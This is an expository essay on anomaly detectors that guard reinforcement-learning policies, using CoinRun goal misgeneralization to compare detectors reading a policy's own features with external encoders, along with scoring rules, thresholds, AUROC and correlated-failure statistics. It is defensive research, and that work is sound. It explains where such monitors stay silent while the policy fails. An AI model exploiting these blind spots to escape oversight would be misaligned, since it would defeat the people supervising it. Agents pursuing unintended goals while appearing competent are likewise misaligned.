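# Anomaly detectors that read a policy's own features and detectors that read an independent encoder

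## What can an anomaly detector read, and how does it turn that into an alarm?

Anomaly detection finds the items in a dataset that differ from what counts as normal. Banks use it to detect fraud, factories use it to monitor machines, and engineers also use it to monitor neural networks. A network that steers a car or plays a game has learned from a finite set of situations, and good results on those are weak evidence of how it will behave in very different ones. An anomaly detector runs beside the network, compares each new input with the training data, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large.

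Researchers call the guarded network a policy when it chooses actions. A policy is a trained model that maps what it observes, such as a game screen or a camera image, to its next action. Each of its layers computes a vector of numbers from the input, and these vectors are the policy's features, or its representation of the input. Many detectors read these features, since the policy computes them anyway. But the training that produced the policy's mistakes also produced its features. If a change in the world doesn't alter the features, a detector that reads only them can't detect the change. A detector that reads something else avoids this particular problem, but it has no access to the policy's actual computation.

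### The coin that moves

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style environments whose levels are generated by algorithm so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it sat in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged and jumped well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

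A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data met in use. The shift here is small, since the enemies and obstacles are of the same kind as before and one object has moved. Langosco and colleagues call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization: the policy keeps its skills under the shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did. The probability of that record is averaged over agents that each optimize some reward function to give $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and over policies that optimize nothing to give $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low but its behaviour looks purposeful, meaning that $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

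*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck in one spot, which a supervisor could notice from its behaviour alone. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully and collected repeated penalties. Goal misgeneralization is a hard test for a warning system because the agent in this second case moves just as it did in training.

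The fault in CoinRun arose because "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in the data favoured the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often in testing. But even the agents that had only ever met the coin at the wall missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would. The coin therefore has some influence on what these agents do, and presumably leaves some trace in their features.

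An alarm helps only if it leads to a response. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) treats detection and reaction as separate parts of a safety monitor. In one robot system it surveys, a human operator can take control when a second model predicts that the robot's perception will perform poorly. In CoinRun, an alarm could pause the game at the first screen with a coin in mid-level and let a supervisor take over, and researchers have since tried this. Every such interruption has a downside. A car that stops for each unfamiliar billboard is of little use, so the alarm rate (the share of inputs or time steps on which the detector raises an alarm) matters as much as the failures the detector catches.

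### Unfamiliar, wrong, or oddly computed

We can ask three different questions about an input: whether it is unlike the training data, whether the policy errs on it, and whether the policy is computing in an unusual way. Much of the confusion about what anomaly detectors achieve comes from measuring the answer to one question and reporting it as the answer to another.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, pull the first two questions apart with a pair of definitions. An input is out-of-distribution when it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Nothing in that definition mentions the model. For the other, let $\Omega(x)$ be the correct answer for an input $x$ and $f(x)$ the model's answer. The scope of the model is the set of inputs on which it is right,

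$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

and an input is out-of-model-scope when it lies outside $D_f$. If engineers retrain the model or replace it with another, the scope will probably change, while the training distribution stays as it was.

The definition of scope fits classifiers best, because a policy often has several acceptable actions. For a policy, the equation should mean that $f(x)$ is one of those actions. Even then, it can be hard to say when the error happened. For example, a step to the right with the coin overhead is a mistake only because the agent never turns back.

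It is also hard to define when an input is out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and gave them to a trained classifier. Its accuracy was 93.7% at a brightness factor of 1, 80.4% at 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. There is no obvious factor at which the images leave the training distribution. A detector that rejected everything at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. Correct answers on unfamiliar inputs are cases of benign novelty, and alarms on them are wasted. The classifier can also get an ordinary-looking image wrong. A detector of unfamiliar inputs raises no alarm on such an image by design, and this miss does harm because the model has failed as well.

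The two questions coincide when every novel input belongs to a class the model has no label for. A classifier that only has the labels "cat" and "dog", for example, will get every frog wrong. Much research on out-of-distribution detection uses tests of this kind. In CoinRun, however, the agent can still take the right action, and whether it does depends on what it learned. Guérin and colleagues conclude that monitors should be tested on whether they catch errors, and they support this with experiments on 27 sets of shifted images.

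Their definitions leave out the third question, about the computation. Some monitors address it fairly directly by recording which neurons in a layer were active on the training data and raising an alarm at a pattern that never occurred there. Unusual patterns and errors can occur separately. If the CoinRun policy has learned something like "jump if there is an obstacle ahead, otherwise run right", it may behave wrongly on a new test level while carrying out exactly the computation that it carried out thousands of times in training. A very bright photograph could push a classifier's hidden layers into values they never took in training while the final label stays correct.

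### What there is to read

Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by whether they attach to the model's inputs, hidden layers or outputs. They call a monitor external if it is a separate component, even when it reads the hidden layers. A narrower definition is more useful for asking whether detector and policy fail together: an external detector reads raw inputs, a separate encoder or other models, without using the policy's features. A detector that reads the policy's hidden features or output distribution is an own-feature detector.

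The policy's output is the easiest thing for a detector to read. A policy for a game usually assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ to each action $a$, and a flat distribution suggests that no action stands out. A simple anomaly score is therefore $1 - \max_a \pi(a \mid x)$. However, neural networks are often very confident on inputs far from their training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that an abnormal input can lie far from the boundary between two classes, and that distance from the boundary produces confidence. Ferreira and colleagues add that output monitors have shown promise on new classes and corrupted images but seem to do worse at finding the model's actual errors. For example, an agent that has learned to run right may be entirely confident in that action even when it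 is a mistake.

Hidden layers carry more information than the output. Early layers keep much of the input's raw detail, while later ones hold more of what the network has computed from it. Which layer a detector should read is an open problem. Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance, since the best layer and method vary by dataset. The choice matters especially for goal misgeneralization, because the coin's position is in the pixels but may fade before it reaches the layer that picks the action.

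A detector that reads raw inputs can be as simple as a set of classical image statistics, which pick up sensor noise, water droplets on a lens or a change in lighting but are poor at detecting new kinds of object. More complex detectors use a separate network trained on the policy's training data. Ferreira and colleagues see this independence as an engineering advantage, because a separate team can build the monitor without access to the model. But they also say that a network's failures are hard to anticipate without looking at the network.

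A frozen encoder is a network that someone else has already trained, usually on far more varied data, and whose weights the detector's builders leave unchanged. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, use four of these for driving scenes, including CLIP, which learned by matching images with their captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. They argue that networks trained on one limited dataset lack features rich enough to describe whatever turns up on a road, and that access to the inner layers of a car's perception system is impractical anyway. Such a detector still depends on the guarded system for its reference data, because its builders establish what normal looks like by passing that system's training images through the encoder.

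An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same job, and the detector measures how far their answers differ. If the policy is a member, the detector is intermediate between internal and external. Its score depends partly on the policy's own output, but also on networks that don't use the policy's features, and one of these can trigger an alarm while the policy's output looks normal. How much the other members add depends on whether they learned anything different from the policy. Langosco and colleagues found the same misbehaviour across several training runs that differed only in their random seed, so an ensemble of such agents could all fail in the same way without disagreeing.

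A different mixture appears in robotics, where some detectors read only the raw input, using features separate from the policy's, but learn from a record of the policy's past failures.

### From a reading to a number

Whatever the detector reads, it has to reduce it to an anomaly score, a number saying how unlike the training data an input looks. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training inputs, $h(x)$ the feature vector of an input $x$, from whatever source, and $s(x)$ the score. A higher $s(x)$ means a less familiar input. (Several of the original papers define a confidence instead, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed.)

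**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee and colleagues start by computing the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top .$$

Here $y_i$ is the class of input $x_i$, $N_c$ is the number of training inputs in class $c$, and $N$ is the number in all. The score of a new input is its distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the spread of the data:

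$$s(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary more. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the mean along the first contributes 25 to the score, while one 5 units from the mean along the second contributes 0.25. A policy has no image classes, so the simplest adaptation fits a single mean and covariance to all its training features.

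The rule assumes that the features of each class follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Lee and colleagues motivate this assumption by noting that normal distributions with a shared covariance would lead to the kind of output layer that classifiers have. But a classifier can have that output layer without normally distributed features, and later researchers ran a formal test that rejected normality for the features they examined. The score can still work well. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also covers Mahalanobis++, a variant that first rescales every feature vector to length 1 so that its original length doesn't affect the score.

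**Nearest-neighbour distance.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the bell-shaped clouds; theirs was the test that rejected normality. Their method stores the rescaled vector $z_i = h(x_i)/\lVert h(x_i)\rVert$ for every training input. For a new input it computes $z$ in the same way, sorts the stored vectors by their distance from $z$, and takes the distance to the $k$-th nearest:

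$$s(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

The experiments used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. A larger $k$ keeps one stray training example from making a strange input look familiar. The method has to store a set of vectors as large as the training set, but fast search methods can query even very large sets in milliseconds.

**Deep SVDD.** The two distances above take the features as given. Deep SVDD (for support vector data description), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*, trains a network $\phi$ with weights $W$ for the sole purpose of detecting anomalies. Training pulls all normal data towards one fixed point $c$:

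$$\min_W\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \lVert W^\ell\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the second term keeps the weights of each layer $\ell$ small. The score is the squared distance that remains, $s(x) = \lVert\phi(x;W^*)-c\rVert^2$, with $W^*$ the weights after training. To bring varied normal inputs close to one point, the network has to pick up what they have in common, and an input without those common properties should land further off.

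A network that maps every input to $c$ brings the first term to zero but cannot detect anomalies. Ruff and colleagues prove that this collapse becomes an optimal solution if training can also move $c$, or if any hidden layer has a bias term, a constant the layer adds regardless of its input. They therefore leave out bias terms and fix $c$ before training, at the mean output of the untrained network on a sample of the data.

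**Random network distillation.** Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, had another purpose in mind: they wanted to reward game agents for reaching places they had not been to before. Their method starts from a network $g$ with random weights that never change. A second network $\hat g$ learns to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on the data collected so far, and the score is its error:

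$$s(x) = \lVert \hat g(x) - g(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The error is small on inputs like those in $\hat g$'s training data. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained $\hat g$ on handwritten digits, using many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on new examples of that digit fell steadily as the digit's share of the training data grew.

Prediction error has other sources besides novelty. If the quantity to predict is random, like the static on a television screen, the error stays high however much data the network gets. A fixed network $g$ removes that source, since it always gives the same output for the same input. In the digit experiment, ordinary training did not make $\hat g$ copy $g$ perfectly everywhere, which would have stopped the detector from ever raising an alarm. Because the random network cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs, Burda and colleagues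 standardize each input dimension and clip it to between −5 and 5. They warn that without such a step the outputs of $g$ may hardly vary.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to restore it. The anomaly score is the **reconstruction error** $s(x) = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, where $\hat x$ is the restored input. The middle layer has room only for the regularities of the training data, so the network should do a poor job of restoring an input that breaks them. Ruff and colleagues point out that the method depends heavily on how narrow this layer is. The network learns to copy any input, however strange, if there is no compression, and can do no better than return the average of the training data if there is too much. The right width can't be determined from normal data alone.

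**Density models.** One can also estimate how probable a feature vector is under the training data and use $s(x) = -\log p(h(x))$. Keser and colleagues fit such models to the outputs of their frozen encoders. A Gaussian mixture describes the data as $K$ overlapping clouds,

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal N(h \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of cloud $k$ and a standard statistical criterion sets the number of clouds. A normalizing flow is more flexible. It learns an invertible function $q$ that turns the tangled distribution of features into a standard bell curve, and then works out the density from

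$$p(h) = \mathcal N(q(h)\mid 0, I)\,\lvert\det J_q(h)\rvert,$$

where the determinant of the Jacobian $J_q$ corrects for how much $q$ stretches or shrinks the space around $h$. At the simple end, Keser and colleagues also try the cosine of the angle between $h(x)$ and the average training vector, which takes a single comparison per image.

**Ensemble disagreement.** With $M$ networks $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and their average output $\bar f(x)$, the usual score is the variance of their answers,

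$$s(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The networks start from different random weights, and training forces them to agree only where there are data. Random network distillation is closely related to this ensemble method. Burda and colleagues show that each coordinate of its output can be treated as one member of an ensemble trained to predict the constant zero, and that the distillation error estimates the ensemble's variance if the ensemble is unbiased.

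### The rule and the features are separate choices

Nearly all these formulas work on any vector. A Mahalanobis distance can use the policy's last hidden layer, the output of CLIP or even raw pixels. Keser and colleagues build their system so that any of several feature extractors can be combined with any of several scoring rules. Random network distillation is similarly flexible. In *HAC Explore* (2021), its two networks take as input either the state of the environment or some function of that state, and the policy's features would be one such function. Reconstruction error and Deep SVDD usually start from raw inputs and learn their own features, but they can also take another network's output. Ensemble disagreement is the exception, because it compares the outputs of whole networks.

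Sun and colleagues showed how much each choice can matter by applying both distances to two versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. One version had ordinary training, and the other had contrastive training, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The figures below are the share of foreign images that each detector wrongly accepted, averaged over five sets of such images, at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones.

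| Scoring rule | Features from ordinary training | Features from contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.94% | 16.52% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 29.15% | 11.07% |

A better rule removed 5 to 9 percentage points of error, and better features removed 18 to 21. This is one dataset with fairly obvious anomalies, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. Which rule did better also depended on the test set. On the ordinary features, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 9% of a set of house-number photographs, against 28% for the nearest-neighbour distance. On a set of photographs of places, it wrongly accepted 84%, against 48%. Still, the table shows why one common comparison is hard to interpret. If an external detector with one rule beats an own-feature detector with another, either the features or the rule could have made the difference.

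The choice of layers used in the score can matter as much. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect house-number photographs with the Mahalanobis distance. Using the last layer alone, they caught 54.5% of the photographs while flagging 5% of the normal images. A weighted sum of the scores from all layers, with weights fitted on validation samples, caught 91.5%. Both scores used the same classifier, so the extra detections came from information in its earlier layers.

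### Thresholds and AUROC

The detector raises an alarm when the score $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. It is hard to choose $t$ from the scores alone. For example, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes the error in random network distillation as an unnormalized distance in a learned space, so a value of 3.7 means nothing by itself.

The standard solution is to set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on normal data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a typical procedure. It fixes a tolerable share $\alpha$ of false alarms, computes the nearest-neighbour distance of each of the $n$ reference inputs, sorts the distances from small to large, and takes the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$. With 10,000 reference inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest distance. This method is very convenient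 because it needs no examples of anomalies, and nobody has examples of unforeseen ones. Keser and colleagues instead set their threshold using a few normal and a few anomalous samples, which requires some idea of what the anomalies will be.

The percentile sets the false-alarm rate only for inputs that resemble the reference data. An autoencoder reconstructs its training images better than new images of the same kind, so a threshold based on the training images will be too low and cause more false alarms than planned. Normal data held back from training give a more accurate threshold. False alarms also accumulate because policies act over many steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a run of 100 steps would have a more than 99% chance of at least one. Successive game screens are far from independent, so the true probability is lower, but a threshold that seems strict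 for single images can still interrupt almost every episode.

The percentile also leaves open how many anomalies the detector will catch. To compare detectors without committing to a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged, as the threshold moves from very strict to very lax. The area under it has a simple meaning:

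$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{anomalous}}) > s(x_{\text{normal}})\big),$$

the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1, and coin-flipping gets 0.5.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high for a detector that does badly at the thresholds anyone would use. In the house-number test of Lee and colleagues, the score based on the classifier's top output probability had an AUROC of 0.90, but it caught only 32% of the foreign images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

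An AUROC also depends on which cases are labelled anomalous. For example, a detector might score every CoinRun level with a moved coin higher than every level with the coin at the wall. If "anomalous" means that the coin has moved, the detector's AUROC is 1. If it means that the agent fails to get the coin, the same scores will usually give a lower AUROC, because even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it while moving right.

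## How can we tell whether a detector's misses coincide with the policy's failures?

A detector's silence does harm only when the policy also fails. The joint miss rate is the share of all cases in which both happen. For a game agent, the natural case is an episode, meaning one attempt at a level. Let $F$ be the event that the policy fails in an episode and $S$ the event that the detector raises no alarm in it. Then

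$$P(F \cap S) = P(F)\,P(S) + \mathrm{Cov}(F,S).$$

The product $P(F)P(S)$ is the joint miss rate we would see if silence had nothing to do with failure. The covariance is positive if the detector is silent more often on failures than on successes, and negative if it is silent less often. Its size depends on how common failures and alarms are, so it helps to rescale it into the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

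$$\phi = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,S)}{\sqrt{P(F)(1-P(F))\,P(S)(1-P(S))}}.$$

Suppose a policy fails in 100 of 1,000 episodes, and three detectors each raise an alarm in 200.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 195 | 180 | 150 |
| Failures missed | 95 | 80 | 50 |
| Joint miss rate | 0.095 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Covariance | +0.015 | 0 | −0.03 |
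| Phi | +0.125 | 0 | −0.25 |

The product is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 in every column. Detector B's joint miss rate equals this product, so B does no better than flagging 200 episodes at random, and detector A does worse. Random alarms at the same rate are therefore a natural baseline.

"Independent" is an awkward word for a good detector, because a good detector is less likely to stay silent when the policy fails, which is a negative correlation. If its silence were statistically independent of the policy's failures, it would be useless. Engineers who want an independent monitor usually mean one built separately, from other data or other features, which may well be a sensible way to build it.

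The comparison is fair only because all three detectors have the same alarm rate. A detector that raises an alarm in every episode has a joint miss rate of zero. The failure and alarm rates also limit phi. With 100 failures and 200 alarms, phi can range only from −0.67, when the detector catches every failure, to +0.17, when it catches none.

An AUROC against "shifted" labels doesn't show whether a detector's misses coincide with the policy's failures. If 200 of the episodes take place on shifted levels and a detector raises its alarm on exactly those, its AUROC is 1 whether 5, 20 or 50 of the policy's 100 failures occur there (columns A, B and C of the table). If the failures are treated as the anomalies instead, with the alarm itself as a two-valued score, the AUROCs are 0.42 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.67 for C. But the joint miss rate depends on the threshold in use, and an AUROC averages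 over thresholds.

### Why separate teams make coinciding errors

Software engineers worked on a version of this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method was expensive and was used mostly in safety-critical engineering, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new experiments now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

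Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this assumption is implausible even if the teams never communicate. They treat the writing of a program as a random draw from all the programs that such teams might write. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on input $x$. Two separate draws both fail on that particular input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

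$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

The first term is the probability that the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance adds to this probability unless every input is equally hard. Some inputs are nearly always harder than others, so the versions nearly always fail together more often than independence predicts. A low failure rate doesn't remove this excess, because the excess comes from the spread of $\theta$.

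Two coins show the same effect. Under one condition, each independently lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, equally likely condition, with probability 0.6. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if they were independent overall.

When failures are rare, two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. On the others, the probability $\theta$ that a random program fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. Overall, a random program fails with probability 0.0058, and two random programs both fail with probability 0.0037, against 0.00003 under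 independence. If one program fails, the chance that the other fails too rises from 0.6% to about 64%, because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard.

Agents trained in the same way from different random seeds fit this model rather well, since each run is a draw from one population. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues ran past the moved coin across several seeds, so $\theta$ is high on many levels with a moved coin and low on ordinary ones. Adding copies helps less than it would if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution of $\theta$ with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and found that a majority vote needed 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula called for five. On inputs where more than half the population fails, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to fail.

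A different way of building the second version can change the result. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalized the model to teams that must use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and the same averaging gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

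A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. If one coin has tails probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 under the two conditions and the other has 0.6 and 0.4, both land tails with probability 0.24, less than independence predicts. Versions with this property are possible in theory, but how often anyone can build them is an empirical question. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* says that a non-negative covariance is likely, and that the Eckhardt–Lee result is the worst that can happen in that case. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the worse of the two same-method pairs.

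For a detector, $\theta_A(x)$ becomes the probability that the policy fails on $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ becomes the probability that the detector does not flag $x$. The covariance is positive for an own-feature detector if the changes that cause failures tend to leave the policy's features looking normal. It is positive for an external detector if the policy tends to fail on inputs whose features in the other encoder also look normal.

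The analogy can mislead, because a detector whose silence is independent of the policy's failures misses most of them. A good program is rarely wrong, so two programs that fail independently rarely fail together. A detector is rightly silent most of the time, so under independence its rate of missed failures, $P(F)P(S)$, is close to $P(F)$. Independent errors do help when the detector is a second model that does the policy's job and raises an alarm if the two disagree. Suppose each model gets a yes-or-no decision wrong 10% of the time, independently. They disagree in 18% of cases and are both wrong in 1%. The correlation between silence and failure is then −0.62, the strongly negative value a detector needs.

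### Twenty-seven programs and a dispute

Knight and Leveson (1986) directly tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared each version's 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure.

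The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates imply about 127 if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine, some 3,000 miles away, also failed on all of those inputs. If that pair had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure.

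Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as forgetting that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Other failures coincided without a shared mistake. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) describes faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs that caused failures on the same inputs. Likewise, an external detector could fail on the same inputs as the policy without sharing any of its features.

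The reply answered Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They had argued that the programs were classroom work produced without proper development standards, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study with six programming languages, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson responded that their programs failed less often than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates, and that in the six-language study the group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincide.

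Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led team that included one of the critics. The team tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected independence. I think this settles the narrow question about independence, but not how large the effect would be in big industrial systems, because all these experiments used students and small programs.

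Diversity can still help when failures are not independent. In the 1986 experiment, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a three-version vote. That is a large improvement, though independence would have given a rate of about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues add that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average improvement does not guarantee that a particular combination will be more reliable.

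### A disagreement alarm with published counts

McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, measured the same effect in a system that uses disagreement between two classifiers as a warning. Both classifiers sort records of network traffic into four levels of severity. One is a random forest, which takes a vote among 500 decision trees, and the other looks up the five most similar training records. On 82,332 test records, the forest was wrong in 19.3% of cases and the look-up method in 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of records, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The phi correlation between their errors was 0.612. The two methods work quite differently, but they read the same 30 features and learned from the same records.

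We can calculate the joint miss rate from the published figures if we treat the forest as the guarded model and disagreement between the two models as the alarm. The models disagreed on 13.75% of records and agreed on a wrong answer for 9,722 records, which gives a joint miss rate of 0.118. Random alarms at the same rate would have given 0.166, so the phi coefficient between the alarm being silent and the forest being wrong is about −0.36. The alarm caught about 39% of the forest's errors, whereas random alarms would catch 14%. A disagreement alarm can therefore be useful even if the two models' errors are strongly correlated. If the errors had been independent, the alarm would have missed at most a fifth of the forest's errors instead of three fifths, but it would also have gone off on more than 31% of records.

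McDonnell and colleagues emphasize a more alarming number. Of the dangerous errors that remained in the system's output, those that rate an attack as less severe than it is, 90.6% occurred when the models agreed. That percentage depends on how the system handles disagreement. It adopts the more severe answer, which removed most of the dangerous errors that occurred when the models disagreed. If the system had simply averaged the two models' probabilities, the same 1,625 silent errors, those made when the models agreed, would have been about 41% of the dangerous ones.

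They also argue that better models make the problem worse because they agree more. A larger forest was half a percentage point more accurate. Its error correlation with the look-up method rose from 0.584 to 0.612, and disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.75%. But the larger forest also used fewer input features, which could also explain these changes. On a second dataset, of hospital readmissions, the correlation rose only from 0.279 to 0.283. The claim is plausible, but these results are weak evidence that it holds generally.

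### Which measure to use

Phi is one of several measures of coinciding errors, and they can give rather different impressions of the same counts. A common alternative is Cohen's kappa. Let $p_o$ be the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ the share expected if their errors were independent. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Researchers call kappa "error consistency" when they apply it to the errors of two classifiers. It suits models of similar accuracy, since it can reach 1 only if both err equally often. For the Virginia and Irvine programs above, kappa is 0.51, lower than the phi of 0.59, because one program failed almost three times as often as the other. Kappa is a poor choice for comparing a detector's silence with the policy's failures. In the 1,000-episode example, it is +0.04 for detector A and −0.08 for detector C, which makes a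 large practical difference look like noise.

Another measure is agreement when both err, the share of joint errors in which the two models give the *same* wrong answer. It matters for disagreement alarms because two different wrong answers still trigger one. In the triage study this share was about 88%, so a disagreement alarm would have missed most joint errors. The measure doesn't apply to a detector that outputs only an anomaly score.

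In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found positive error correlations between every pair of housing-price models they trained. For classification errors, they use a coefficient called $\phi_K$, which is different from the phi used here. It runs from 0 to 1 and has no sign, so it can show that silence and failure are related, but not whether the relation is harmful, like detector A's, or helpful, like detector C's.

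The joint miss rate at a stated alarm rate is the most important figure for a detector, and phi summarizes how far that rate departs from what random alarms would give. Any single coefficient still depends on the mix of test cases. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number could describe a dependence that varies from input to input, and the same doubt applies here. A detector could have a negative phi across a whole test set because it catches every failure under bad lighting, yet miss every failure caused by a moved coin.

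### What a study has to record

The joint miss rate equals the policy's failure rate times the share of failures the detector misses. A study can therefore report the failure rate, the alarm rate and the share of failures caught, all at the same threshold, instead of all four counts. The triage figures meet this standard for single traffic records.

When researchers count by episode, an alarm that comes after the agent has passed the coin for good should count as no alarm, since nobody can act on it in time. The researchers also have to let the policy continue after an alarm while they collect the counts. If a supervisor takes over, the researchers can't know whether the policy would have failed, so they can't distinguish a false alarm from one that prevented a failure.

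The number of failures limits what such a test can show. In the 1,000-episode example, random alarms would catch 20 failures on average and between about 13 and 27 in 95% of repetitions, so a detector that caught 25 might well be no better than chance. Showing that the joint miss rate is very low takes far more data. By the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues give, 99% confidence in a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 episodes without a joint miss, and a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. For software that lives depend on, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* against avoiding this testing by multiplying two models' separately measured error rates, because no feasible experiment can justify the independence this assumes at such low failure rates.

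## Why might a policy's own features hide the change that makes it fail?

An own-feature detector and the policy it guards work from the same vector. Let $h(x)$ be the policy's features at some layer, $g$ the rest of the network and $r$ the detector's scoring rule. The policy's action probabilities are $g(h(x))$, and the anomaly score is $r(h(x))$. Suppose a familiar input $x$ and a changed input $x'$ have the same features. Then

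$$h(x)=h(x') \;\Rightarrow\; r(h(x))=r(h(x')) \ \text{ and }\ g(h(x))=g(h(x')).$$

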